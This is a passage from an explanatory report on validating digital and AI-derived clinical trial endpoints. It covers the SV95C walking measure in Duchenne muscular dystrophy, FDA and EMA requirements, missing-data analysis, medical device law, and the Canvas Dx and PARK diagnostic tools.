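The published 0.194 m/s is therefore right only for a trial that records a full month each time, and even then it may be too low. A cold, a school holiday or a badly fitted strap can affect both halves of a month, and comparing the halves doesn't reveal errors they share. Sysnav also compared consecutive months in 52 boys, and the differences had an SD of 0.136 m/s. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.27 m/s, as large as the figure for half-months. In 81 boys, changes over three months had an SD of 0.113 m/s, which would give 0.22 m/s. A realistic threshold for one boy is probably between 0.22 and 0.27 m/s.

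The choice of recording days can also create false changes. In ten boys, SV95C differed between weekdays and weekends by an average of about 7%, or around 0.11 m/s. A boy who wore the sensor only on school days at first and mostly at weekends later could therefore appear to change when he hadn't.

### Detecting decline and response to treatment

A measure with little error may still miss real changes, as the program that repeats old scores does. **Responsiveness** is a measure's ability to detect change when it occurs. A common statistic for it is the standardised response mean, the average change divided by the SD of the changes.

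Among boys on a stable dose of steroids, the standard treatment, median SV95C fell by 0.044 m/s after three months, 0.067 after six, 0.110 after nine and 0.204 after twelve. The number of boys dropped from 81 to 28 over that time, but 17 boys with data at every visit showed nearly the same pattern.

The median fall over a year is only slightly above the published minimal detectable change and below the more realistic thresholds, so a doctor can't reliably detect a typical year's decline in one boy. As with video scores, decline is easier to detect in a group. In the 28 boys followed for a year, the mean fall was 0.241 m/s, with a standard error of about 0.044.

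The more useful comparison is with the six-minute walk in the same boys:

| Months | Boys | Mean change in SV95C | Standardised response mean | Mean change in six-minute walk | Standardised response mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | −0.067 m/s | 0.54 | −1.0 m | 0.03 |
| 6 | 35 | −0.087 m/s | 0.66 | +1.1 m | 0.02 (improvement) |
| 9 | 24 | −0.132 m/s | 0.61 | −39.6 m | 0.97 |
| 12 | 20 | −0.229 m/s | 0.87 | −37.6 m | 0.78 |

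The main advantage of SV95C is that it detects decline sooner. It showed decline at three and six months, when six-minute walk distance had barely changed. Growth may partly explain the difference. Among healthy children, older ones walked further in six minutes than younger ones but had about the same SV95C, so growing taller could hide early muscle loss in the walk test. At nine months, though, the six-minute walk was more responsive, and at twelve months the two measures were close.

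Sysnav used these figures to estimate how many patients a trial would need. With the twelve-month data from all 28 boys, its formula gives 15 per arm for 80% power, assuming the drug stops the decline completely. If the drug only halved the decline, the trial would need four times as many, or about 60 per arm.

*Stride Velocity 95th Centile Detects Decline in Ambulatory Function Over Shorter Intervals* (Rabbia, Guridi Ormazabal and colleagues, 2024) reports on SPITFIRE, the first phase 3 Duchenne trial to include SV95C as a secondary endpoint. Among 47 boys aged 6 to 11, the standardised response mean at 12 weeks was 0.50 for SV95C and 0.03 for the six-minute walk. At 48 weeks the figures were 0.89 and 0.93. These results aren't independent of the evidence Sysnav gave EMA, which already included boys from SPITFIRE.

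At 24 weeks in SPITFIRE, 45 of the 47 boys had a six-minute walk result, but only 27 had the required 50 hours of sensor data. If boys who were doing badly were more likely to stop wearing the sensor, the remaining data would understate the decline.

The researchers stopped the trial early because the drug, taldefgrobep alfa, appeared not to work, so the trial couldn't show whether SV95C detects a drug's benefit. The best evidence on that comes from 11 boys who started taking steroids, which are known to help. Their median SV95C rose by 0.090 m/s after three months, and in the seven measured at six months it had risen by 0.211 m/s. There was no control group, but boys already on a stable dose slowed over the same periods, so growing older probably doesn't explain the improvement. The result is encouraging, but a randomised trial of an effective drug would be much stronger evidence.

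### Whether SV95C follows the same changes as other tests

In 107 boys, SV95C and the six-minute walk had a baseline rank correlation of 0.66 and a Pearson correlation of 0.68. The two measures therefore share less than half their variance (0.68² = 0.46), though EMA describes them as highly correlated.

Random error explains little of the gap. Sysnav's figures imply a reliability of about 0.94 for a month of SV95C and 0.93 for the six-minute walk. By the ceiling formula given earlier, two measures of the same ability with those reliabilities would correlate at up to about 0.93. SV95C and the walk test must therefore measure partly different things. One difference is running, which the walk test forbids and the ankle sensor records. The correlation was weaker among the faster boys, which is consistent with this explanation. Recording running may make SV95C a better measure of a boy's abilities,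 but it also makes SV95C a worse substitute for the walk test.

The correlations between *changes* were much lower. Changes in SV95C at three, six and nine months were almost uncorrelated with changes in the six-minute walk (between −0.09 and 0.09). Sysnav replied that the older tests had not yet detected any decline, so there was little change for SV95C to correlate with. EMA accepted this only in part, because the older tests did show decline by nine and twelve months.

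At twelve months the correlation rose to 0.44, but with only 15 boys it wasn't statistically significant. Rabbia and colleagues report the same 0.44 and also found a correlation of 0.68 between changes in SV95C and in stair-climbing speed. Sysnav's analysis used the *time* taken to climb the stairs instead, and gave only −0.27. Speed is probably the fairer scale, because a few boys who became very slow on the stairs can dominate an average of times, but it is still uncomfortable that the result depends so much on the scale.

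### How large a change matters to patients

Even a real change may be too small to matter. To estimate how large a change must be to matter, researchers compare changes in the score with an **anchor**, a separate judgement of whether the patient has changed, usually made by patients, parents or clinicians. The average score change among patients judged slightly worse is a reasonable estimate of the smallest meaningful decline.

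Sysnav used clinicians' ratings of 12 boys after 48 weeks:

| Clinician's rating | Boys | Mean change in SV95C | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 4 | −0.175 m/s | −0.025 m/s |
| No change | 5 | −0.302 m/s | −0.210 m/s |
| Worse | 3 | −0.370 m/s | −0.280 m/s |

The groups are in the expected order, but even the boys whom clinicians rated as improved had slowed on average. The difference in mean change between the "no change" and "worse" groups was 0.07 m/s. If changes vary as much within these groups as they did among the 28 boys followed for a year, the standard error of that difference is about 0.17 m/s, so it could easily be due to chance. All three boys in the last group were rated "much worse", so even a larger group of such boys couldn't be used to identify the smallest decline that matters.

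Parents' answers to a mobility questionnaire gave a similar result. Nine boys whose mobility scores were stable had slowed by 0.221 m/s on average, and six whose scores had worsened had slowed by 0.293 m/s.

The anchor may have been flawed. The clinicians' ratings of *change* had a strong rank correlation with the boys' SV95C at the end of the study (−0.82, where a higher rating means worse) but a weaker one with the change in SV95C (−0.40, not significant). Clinicians may have rated how well a boy was walking that day, because it is difficult to remember how he walked a year earlier. A better study would show them videos from both dates in random order. It would also need many more patients. Estimating the average change among boys rated slightly worse to within 0.05 m/s would take about 85 such boys, which is a lot for a rare disease.

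Sysnav nevertheless proposed that a change of about 0.10 m/s was meaningful, and gave several other reasons. One was that walking 0.10 m/s faster for six minutes adds 36 metres, which researchers already considered a meaningful gain on the walk test. But SV95C describes a boy's fastest strides, and he doesn't keep up that speed for six minutes. At their average SV95C of 1.59 m/s, the boys would have covered 571 metres in six minutes, but they walked 390. EMA also objected to using one measure of walking speed to establish what change is meaningful on another.

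Sysnav added that 0.10 m/s exceeds the measurement error of 0.070 m/s. But that figure is the error in a single score, and the error in a change between two scores is about 0.099 m/s. About one in six boys whose condition is stable would therefore appear to slow by 0.10 m/s or more by chance.

The EMA concluded that the evidence did not justify treating a change of 0.10 to 0.20 m/s as clinically meaningful. Servais, Strijbos and colleagues, who include Sysnav employees, still call that range clinically meaningful in *Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification of a digital primary efficacy endpoint* (2024). Researchers planning a trial should not use that range to decide whether an individual boy has responded to a drug.

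Top speed may also not be what families care about most. Sysnav surveyed 92 people, mostly parents in the United States. When asked to choose up to three signs of better walking, 31 of the 62 who answered chose less fatigue, 25 chose walking further before stopping, and only three chose walking fast. When asked directly, 26 of 45 agreed that a change in top speed represents an improvement. The second question is leading, so the first is probably the better guide to what families value.

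### Why EMA accepted SV95C in 2023

Despite these criticisms, the EMA's committee for human medicines accepted SV95C as a primary endpoint on 20 July 2023. It argued mainly that SV95C could substitute for the six-minute walk, because the two are correlated and SV95C is more sensitive to change. The agency also valued SV95C because it covers weeks of ordinary life and depends less on a boy's motivation or condition on the day of a clinic visit.

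The acceptance has several conditions:

- The patients must be able to walk and be at least four years old. The evidence for including four-year-olds was mainly that they wore the sensor as reliably as older boys.
- The trial must be a superiority trial, which tests whether a drug is better than the comparison treatment.
- Established tests, as secondary endpoints, must show consistent results. A significant effect on SV95C alone does not make the trial a success.
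- Researchers may use another wearable device if they show that it measures strides accurately and reliably.

The correlation at baseline is the weakest part of EMA's case, since it is weak evidence that the two measures follow the same changes. The decline over time in untreated patients and the improvement after steroids are better evidence, and they support using SV95C to compare groups. EMA also requires consistent secondary results, which limits the damage if SV95C turns out to respond to something that doesn't matter to patients. It already required this of trials using the six-minute walk, so it was not holding the new measure to a lower standard.

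In the United States, SV95C was under review in the FDA's own qualification programme in April 2024, according to Rabbia and colleagues.

To gather equivalent evidence for a video score of finger tapping, researchers would first find the minimal detectable change by filming stable patients on several days, at the same time after their medication. They would then follow patients long enough for some to get slightly worse, and ask them whether they had noticed. A single video will probably give a much noisier estimate of how a patient is doing than the sensor does, because a tapping test contains only ten taps and a month of walking contains thousands of strides.

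## Meeting regulators' requirements

Drug regulators assess whether a measure can support a conclusion about a drug. The EMA's acceptance of SV95C allows a drug company to use it as the main outcome of a Duchenne trial. To sell the ankle sensor to doctors as a guide to adjusting a boy's steroids, a company would have to satisfy medical device law, which covers whether a product is safe and accurate enough to use on individual patients.

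Much of the evidence that supports using a tool in drug trials also supports using it in clinics, but meeting the requirements for one use doesn't guarantee meeting them for the other. For example, a constant offset in the tool's scores does little harm in a randomised trial but can lead to wrong treatment decisions in a clinic. A tool that helps doctors make a diagnosis may also be too coarse to detect a drug's effect over six months.

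Researchers can use scoring software in a US trial without getting it authorised for sale. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Technologies for Remote Data Acquisition in Clinical Investigations* (2023), devices intended for use in trials are exempt from most device requirements if the trial follows the rules for investigational devices. A device that poses a significant risk to participants may need a separate application, but the agency expects this to be uncommon for sensors and software.

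### What the FDA asks of a measure in a drug trial

The 2023 guidance and the August 2026 paper on digitally derived measures contain recommendations, so a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) can propose another approach. Both start with the measure's purpose. The sponsor should name an aspect of daily life that matters to patients, then the "concept of interest" (the ability or symptom to be measured), and explain how the two are connected.

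In a Parkinson's trial, the aspect of daily life might be getting dressed without help, the concept of interest might be slowness of the hands, and the measure might be average tapping speed in a weekly video. Tapping speed may be a poor measure of slowness, or slowness may not be what makes dressing difficult. For example, patients who tap faster after treatment may still struggle with buttons if tremor is their main problem.

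A measurement needs less justification if it only moves an existing test into the home. In the FDA's example, patients weigh themselves at home instead of in the clinic, and the sponsor may only have to show that the scales work. A developer would find it hard to argue that a video version of Part III is also an existing endpoint, because the software can't test rigidity or balance, and its ratings of the movements it can assess often differ from clinicians' ratings.

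The FDA wants sponsors to explain whether a new endpoint reflects how patients feel, function or survive, and whether the drug's effect on it would be meaningful to patients. Sponsors should also explain how the endpoint relates to those that have supported approval of similar drugs, and whether it measures severity reliably enough to show progression. The agency also suggests checking whether the new measure detects the effect of a drug that already works according to an established endpoint. The improvement in SV95C after boys started steroids is evidence of this kind.

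The sponsor then has to show that the measure is fit for its context of use. The sponsor may be able to use some existing evidence, because the FDA accepts a manufacturer's data on whether a sensor records acceleration accurately. Evidence about the algorithm is harder to reuse because it has to come from the target patients.

Sponsors also have to plan enough recording for the chosen statistic. In 1,000 strides, 50 are faster than the 95th centile, but in 100 strides only five are, so one unusual burst of running could move the result considerably. A median from the same 100 strides would be much steadier. The FDA therefore advises sponsors to work out how many minutes of data they need for a reliable estimate, and how missing periods affect that estimate.

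Usability studies test whether patients can follow the instructions at home throughout the trial. People with tremor may need large buttons, and people with memory problems may forget to charge a device. If patients will use the device at home, the FDA wants those measurements compared with measurements from the same device in a clinic. It also warns that participants who can see their own results may change their behaviour. Someone who sees a low step count may go for a walk, and the trial would then partly measure the effect of the display.

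Sponsors should look for sources of error before the trial starts. One of the FDA's examples is a patient who starts using a walking stick halfway through the trial. The sensor's readings may be accurate, but the change in walking no longer reflects the drug alone. The statistical plan has to specify in advance how the analysis will treat such events. It should also account for scores that drift over time in patients whose disease hasn't changed.

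The 2026 paper is looser than it should be about what evidence is enough. It lists four ways to support clinical validity: the measure can match patients' or clinicians' impressions of severity, stay stable when they report no change, distinguish groups with different disease status, or follow reported changes. The "or" suggests that one of these might be enough. But the SV95C results showed that distinguishing mild from severe disease is weak evidence that a measure can detect a drug's effect, so a sponsor planning a trial would be wise to show all four.

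For a primary endpoint in a pivotal trial (the main outcome of a trial meant to support approval), the FDA expects the developer to set performance thresholds and then validate the software prospectively, on new data from the target patients. Validation for an exploratory endpoint, which can suggest ideas for later trials but isn't used to decide whether a drug works, may rely on existing recordings or on evidence from a related group of patients.

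It therefore makes sense for developers to first include a video score as an exploratory endpoint in one trial, then use the recordings to estimate the score's error and choose a pass mark, and then validate the score prospectively before relying on it in a pivotal trial.

### The deficiencies reviewers keep finding

At a public meeting on 27 August 2026, the FDA statistician Cynthia Fisher described problems in the submissions the agency receives. Al-Faruque (2026) reports the talk in detail in *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*.

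One of the most common faults is that nobody has validated the algorithm in patients like those who will be in the trial. Sponsors often send results from healthy volunteers or a population with different demographics. Some leave whole age groups or levels of severity out of the training data. Fisher said that the resulting bias can be extremely hard to detect or correct afterwards.

Suppose a patient with a shuffling gait takes 5,000 steps a day, and an algorithm developed on healthy people detects 60% of those steps, or 3,000. A drug makes the patient's steps more distinct, so the algorithm now detects 80%, or 4,000. The recorded step count rises by a third, although the patient walks no more than before. The drug has had a real effect on gait, but it appears in the trial's results as an increase in walking. Without a separate record of the patient's steps, researchers can't tell this from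 a real increase in activity using the final data.

Fisher also criticised choosing endpoints because a device happens to produce them or because they are easy to analyse. If a sensor measures daily steps, top speed and time spent upright, the sponsor should be able to use evidence from patients to justify its choice among them and any threshold it sets. Reviewers may ask for interviews showing that the measure reflects patients' experience. Such interviews would have been useful earlier in the development of SV95C, because few parents chose walking fast as a sign of improvement.

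A device's clearance for sale doesn't prove that its output is a valid endpoint. Clearance shows that the device measures something accurately under the conditions in the company's application, but not that the measurement can support a conclusion about a drug in different patients and under a different protocol. For the same reason, a sponsor can't assume that an endpoint validated for one trial is valid for the next unless the two populations are similar enough.

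Trial sites can also introduce errors. If one clinic teaches patients to wear a sensor tightly above the ankle and another lets them wear it loosely, the resulting difference in readings may look like a difference between patients. Fisher recommended writing standard training on placement, charging and troubleshooting into the protocol before the first patient enrols.

### When patients remove the sensor on their worst days

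The remaining deficiency on Fisher's list is about missing data. Sponsors usually explain what they will do if a patient drops out of the trial, but a patient can stay to the end and still have large gaps in the recording. Fisher said that the plan has to cover every level at which the software combines data:

| Level | Example of missing data | What the plan should specify |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in a day | The battery runs out at 4 pm | How many hours make a valid day |
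| Days in a recording period | The patient leaves the sensor off while ill | How many days are enough, and how to treat the others |
| Recording periods in a trial | The patient has no data for month six | How to estimate the missing result |
| Patients | The patient leaves the trial | How to include the patient in the final comparison |

The second row can do the most damage without anyone noticing. Suppose a trial counts steps for 30 days. Every patient takes 6,000 steps on a good day and 2,000 on a bad one. Patients on placebo have 12 bad days, and the drug reduces this to six. But on two-thirds of their bad days, patients feel too ill to put the sensor on, so each placebo patient is missing eight days of data and each patient on the drug is missing four.

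| | Placebo | Drug | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 30 days | 4,400 steps | 5,200 steps | 800 steps |
| Average over recorded days | 5,273 steps | 5,692 steps | 420 steps |

The trial underestimates the drug's benefit by almost half, because the sensor misses more bad days in the group that has more of them. If patients removed the sensor on every bad day, both groups would average 6,000 steps and the drug would appear to do nothing.

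A plan that deals only with missing patients wouldn't help. Everyone in this trial has at least 22 days of data and would meet a requirement of, say, 14 valid days, so the patient-level analysis would have no missing data.

Missing data can also make a useless drug look effective. Suppose the drug doesn't reduce the number of bad days but causes nausea on them, so treated patients leave the sensor off on eight of their 12 bad days, while placebo patients leave it off on four. Both groups actually average 4,400 steps, but the recorded averages would be 5,273 on the drug and 4,769 on placebo, a false benefit of about 500 steps.

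Statisticians can test how much a result depends on the missing days by filling them in under several assumptions. In the first example, if patients took as many steps on missing days as on the average recorded day, the benefit stays at 420. If they took 4,000 steps on each missing day, it rises to 533, and if they took 2,000, it rises to 800, the true benefit. The drug shows a benefit under all three assumptions, though the size is uncertain. In the second example, the benefit disappears if patients took 2,000 steps on each missing day. Because that assumption is plausible, the result is weak evidence that the drug works.

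Fisher said reviewers are more comfortable with moderate amounts of missing data if the sponsor has specified these sensitivity analyses in advance. Otherwise the sponsor could try several and report the most favourable. Reviewers may also ask how the result changes with the definition of a valid day or week.

To judge which assumption is plausible, researchers need to know why the data are missing. Fisher suggested collecting device error codes, patients' diaries and site logs. A transmission fault probably has nothing to do with how the patient felt, but a diary entry such as "stayed in bed" suggests that the missing day was a bad one. Sponsors can prevent some of the gaps. The 2023 guidance suggests reminders, automatic alerts and a trial period before the study begins. Jessica Zhou, a digital health specialist at the FDA, told the same meeting that minimum wear times can trigger alerts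 early enough for a site to replace a faulty device.

Video studies have the same problem. Patients may postpone filming until their medication is working, and a person with severe tremor may be unable to set up the phone. The missing videos would then be disproportionately those of severe symptoms.

### How much scrutiny an AI model needs

If an AI model produces the measure, the sponsor may also have to show that the model itself is credible. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a seven-step process:

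1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will inform the answer.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

In this framework, risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong answer would be. The FDA gives the example of a hypothetical drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts which trial participants are at low risk of this reaction, and those participants go home after dosing instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Nothing else informs that choice, and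 a wrong prediction could be fatal, so influence, consequence and overall risk are all high.

In a second example, a model checks whether vials of an injectable drug are full enough. A mistake could again be serious. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium.

By the same reasoning, a video score used as the sole primary endpoint of a pivotal trial would be high-risk, because the trial's conclusion would depend on it and a wrong conclusion could lead regulators to approve an ineffective drug. If blinded clinicians also rated every patient and their ratings decided the result, the software would have much less influence.

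The level of risk determines how much the sponsor has to document and how strict the performance criteria should be. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for everything on its list, including how the developers obtained and labelled their data, chose the model's features and prevented overfitting. The test data must be independent of the development data, for example by coming from a different trial or health system. The sponsor should also report how well the reference method performs and give confidence intervals for all performance estimates. A submission would clearly be incomplete if its study compared the software with a single clinician of unknown reliability.

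If the model isn't credible enough, the sponsor can collect more data, test it more rigorously, change the modelling approach or restrict its use. It can also add other evidence so that less depends on the model, but this makes sense only if that evidence is independent. Asking a clinician to approve each score may not reduce the software's influence. When pathologists reviewed AIM-NASH's scores, for example, agreement with the panel was almost unchanged. The draft says that where a person is involved, the evaluation should cover the person and the model working together.

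The framework sets no minimum accuracy for high-risk models. Sponsors have to negotiate it with the FDA, which is one reason the agency urges them to discuss the risk assessment and the plan before carrying out the plan.

The framework isn't final. In its August 2026 paper, the FDA still called it a draft, and described a credibility assessment as something developers "might consider". The timing of a final version is uncertain because several senior officials have left, including Marty Makary, the commissioner, and Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft listed as a contact at the agency, said it was unclear who now leads its AI work, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

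Sponsors would still be unwise to wait. On 14 January 2026, the EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which also call for a risk-based approach (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). A plan that follows the draft should therefore answer many of the questions either regulator is likely to ask.

### Qualification or review within one drug application

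A developer can seek acceptance of a measure for general use or only for a particular drug's trials. EMA calls the first route "qualification of novel methodologies". The developer submits a proposed context of use and supporting evidence. EMA's experts review them and raise questions, as they did about the margin for AIM-NASH and the meaningful change for SV95C.

If the evidence is immature, EMA can give confidential advice on what further studies to do. It can also issue a public letter of support for a promising method. If the evidence is sufficient, its committee for human medicines publishes a draft qualification opinion for comment and then adopts a final one. Other companies can then rely on the opinion in their own trials if they keep to the stated context of use.

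The FDA has similar voluntary programmes for drug development tools. According to its 2023 guidance, a qualified digital technology can support later submissions with the same context of use. Acceptance by one agency doesn't bind the other. The FDA qualified AIM-NASH separately, about nine months after the EMA did.

In the second route, the drug's sponsor presents the measure as part of its own development programme, and the reviewers judge it along with the rest of the trial design. The sponsor needs to show only that the measure works for that trial, and can discuss problems with the reviewers before enrolling patients. But another company with a similar drug may have to justify the measure again, often without seeing the first company's evidence.

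Most digital endpoints probably reach trials this way, since few are qualified compared with the number in use. More than 130 drug and biotech companies had used over 1,300 AI-powered digital endpoints by August 2025, according to the consultant Burrell (2025) in *Where The FDA And EMA Stand On Digital Endpoints*.

Qualification takes longer. The EMA accepted SV95C as a secondary endpoint four years before it accepted it as a primary one. A company whose pivotal trial starts next year would do better to talk to its reviewers directly. A sensor manufacturer that wants many companies to use its measure has more to gain from qualification.

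Qualification also helps outsiders check the evidence, because EMA publishes it along with the agency's reservations. Outsiders could check the calculations behind SV95C's measurement error only because EMA had published the underlying figures. But a qualification opinion doesn't guarantee that a trial using the measure will succeed or that regulators will approve the drug.

### Selling scoring software in the United States

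Software that a company sells to diagnose a disease or guide treatment is generally a medical device under US law. The FDA has three main routes for authorising devices. In the most common, 510(k) clearance, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If no suitable predecessor exists and the risk is low to moderate, the company can request a De Novo classification, which creates a new category that later products can be compared against. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

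A 510(k) clearance can rest largely on comparison with an older product. If the older product was only modestly accurate, the new one may be no better. A clinic that wants to know how well a cleared movement score works still has to read the validation study and check which patients were in it.

Some software for doctors is exempt. Congress took certain decision-support programs out of the definition of a device in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The law firm McDermott, in *FDA loosens the reins*, lists four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

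- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that acquires signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

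Most of the automated assessments described so far would fail the first condition. A program that reads acceleration from a wrist sensor analyses a signal. One that follows a patient's fingers through a video analyses a series of images and turns them into a pattern of movement. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by another law firm, AGG, notes that under the 2026 guidance repeated or sequential measurements count as a pattern, but a measurement at a single point in time does not. This clarification is unlikely to help software that measures how taps slow down or shrink.

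The exemption could cover a later step, after a neurologist has examined and scored the patient. Suppose the neurologist enters a Part III total of 37, and a program shows that the clinic reviews medication at 35 or more, along with the guideline and the patient's previous scores. The program doesn't analyse a signal, and the neurologist can check the basis for its output in seconds. If the company added a feature that scored the patient from video, that feature would need its own assessment under device law.

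Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. The revision changes very little for developers of movement scores. Regulation is less settled for language models that rate patients from text. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA has asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices.

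### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

EMA qualifies measures for drug trials, but it doesn't authorise scoring software for sale. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must show that its product meets the legal requirements and then put a CE mark on it. For all but the lowest-risk software, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the evidence first.

A device's class depends on its intended use and the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A tapping score that helps a neurologist adjust a patient's medication might therefore be in class IIa, while the same score used to choose patients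 for deep brain stimulation would probably be in class IIb, because that treatment requires brain surgery.

EU device law has no direct equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations that a doctor can check. A program that compares a typed-in score with a treatment threshold could be exempt in the United States but still count as a device in the EU if it interprets an individual patient's data to support a treatment decision.

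The EU's AI Act will add further duties for manufacturers of high-risk AI. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess the product. That covers most software that scores patients to guide their care. Manufacturers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check that their data are suitable and representative, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A validation study that reports errors separately for each patient group would help satisfy several of these duties.

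An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime, so manufacturers still need clinical evidence to sell scoring software.

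### An authorised aid for diagnosing autism

Canvas Dx, made by the US company Cognoa, shows what evidence can be enough for authorisation. The FDA granted it a De Novo classification in 2021 as an aid to diagnosing autism in children aged 18 to 72 months whose parents or doctors are worried about their development. Doctors can't base a diagnosis on Canvas Dx alone.

The software combines a questionnaire answered by a parent, another answered by a doctor, and trained analysts' observations from two short home videos. A machine-learning model then returns a positive result, a negative result or no result. The analysts are therefore part of the rater, and a change in their training could alter the results even if the software stayed the same.

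*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder* (Megerian and colleagues, 2022) reports the pivotal study, a prospective, double-blinded study that 425 children completed. The reference diagnosis was one that at least two independent specialists agreed on. This design is stronger than that of most of the movement studies because the children were the kind the tool is meant for and the reference diagnosis didn't depend on one person's judgement.

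| Software's result | Autism, according to specialists | No autism, according to specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 |
| No result | 58 | 232 |
| Total | 122 | 303 |

Among the 135 children who received a positive or negative result, sensitivity was 98.4% and specificity 78.9%. These figures exclude the 68% of children for whom the software gave no result. The software correctly identified 63 of all 122 children with autism, or 52%.

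A doctor with a result needs to know how often such results are right. About 81% of the positive results (95% interval 70% to 89%) and 98% of the negative results (91% to nearly 100%) were correct. A positive result is therefore a good reason to continue the diagnostic process, but roughly one in five was wrong. If 10% of the children had autism instead of 29%, and the software otherwise performed the same way, only about 54% of its positive results would be correct.

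Withholding a result when the information is unclear is a reasonable safeguard, since a forced answer would probably be wrong more often. But doctors mustn't treat "no result" as reassurance. A fifth of the children who got no result had autism, and Megerian and colleagues report that 91% had at least one neurodevelopmental condition. Those children still need a specialist, so the tool can shorten the wait for a minority of families but can't replace specialist assessment.

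The authorisation also doesn't make Canvas Dx a valid endpoint for a trial of an autism therapy. The study tested whether the software could help identify autism on one occasion. A child whose communication improved greatly during the trial might still get a positive result at the end, because Canvas Dx reports whether autism is likely, not how severe it is.

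## Testing the score in other patients, devices and settings

Megerian and colleagues' figures for how often Canvas Dx is right apply only to children like those in their study. The figures might differ for children with milder difficulties or for videos from worse phones, even though the software is the same. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a tool and the data the tool receives in use. FDA reviewers are concerned about it when a sponsor has validated an algorithm only in healthy volunteers.

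### How new data can differ

Different shifts affect the results in different ways, so a team whose software does worse at a new clinic can sometimes work out why.

| What differs | Example | What usually happens to the results |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A tool tested on moderate disease meets early disease | Sensitivity and AUC fall, because mild cases look more like healthy people |
| Age | The healthy people at the new clinic are older | Specificity falls, because slowness in old age can resemble disease |
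| Other illnesses | Some patients have arthritis or have had a stroke | Scores are too high and false positives increase |
| Prevalence | A tool moves from a specialist clinic to general screening | Sensitivity and specificity may not change, but more of the positive results are wrong |
| Camera or sensor | A new phone records fewer frames per second | The same patient gets a different score on each device |
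| Supervision | Patients film themselves at home | More recordings are unusable, and scores vary more |
| Reference label | The new site diagnoses people by a different method | Measured accuracy changes, although the software would give the same people the same scores |

Patients, devices and settings usually don't change one at a time. Patients who film themselves at home may be younger, have milder disease and own better cameras than patients at a hospital, so comparing overall accuracy in the two places won't show which difference affected it. A study can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time, for example by filming the same patients with two cameras on the same afternoon.

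### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

As with Canvas Dx and the cerebral palsy software, a positive result is less likely to be right where the disease is rarer. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, and 1,000 people take the test.

| | 50% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 425 | 17 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 147 |
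| Positive results that are right | 85% | 10% |
| Negative results that are right | 85% | 99.6% |

The general formula is:

*Share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

At 2% prevalence, healthy people outnumber patients by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the positive results. Specificity would have to rise to about 98% for half of the positives to be right. Negative results are right 99.6% of the time, but 98% of the people tested were already healthy, so this is only a small improvement.

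Performance is likely to be worse than this in real screening, because people found by screening tend to have milder disease than people already attending a clinic, which also lowers sensitivity.

### PARK with and without supervision

PARK is a web-based screening tool for Parkinson's. Users sit at a webcam, tap finger and thumb together, smile three times and read aloud "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". In *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (2026), Islam, Adnan and colleagues tested the finished model on three groups whose data they had not used for training. The first group came from the studies that supplied the training data. The second were clients and caregivers at a wellness centre in Ohio, where staff could help. The third, recruited across the United States, used PARK at home without help.

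| Group | Sessions | With Parkinson's | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development studies | 162 | 59% | 86.5% | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Wellness centre, supervised | 91 | 54% | 85.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Home, unsupervised | 67 | 45% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 75.8% |

PARK was about 80% accurate in all three groups, so there is no sign that it did much worse without supervision. But the groups contained different people, and if the home volunteers were easier to classify, that could hide worse performance at home.

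Islam and colleagues report that positive results were significantly less reliable at home than in the other groups. This is because a smaller share of the home sessions came from people with Parkinson's. If the share had been 59%, as in the first group, about 85% of the positive results would have been right, compared with 81% in the first group. The researchers also call sensitivity at home significantly lower than in the first group, but PARK flagged 25 of 30 patients at home, and flagging one more would have eliminated the difference. Their significance test treated 1,000 resampled versions of each result as new observations, which can make a trivial difference look significant.

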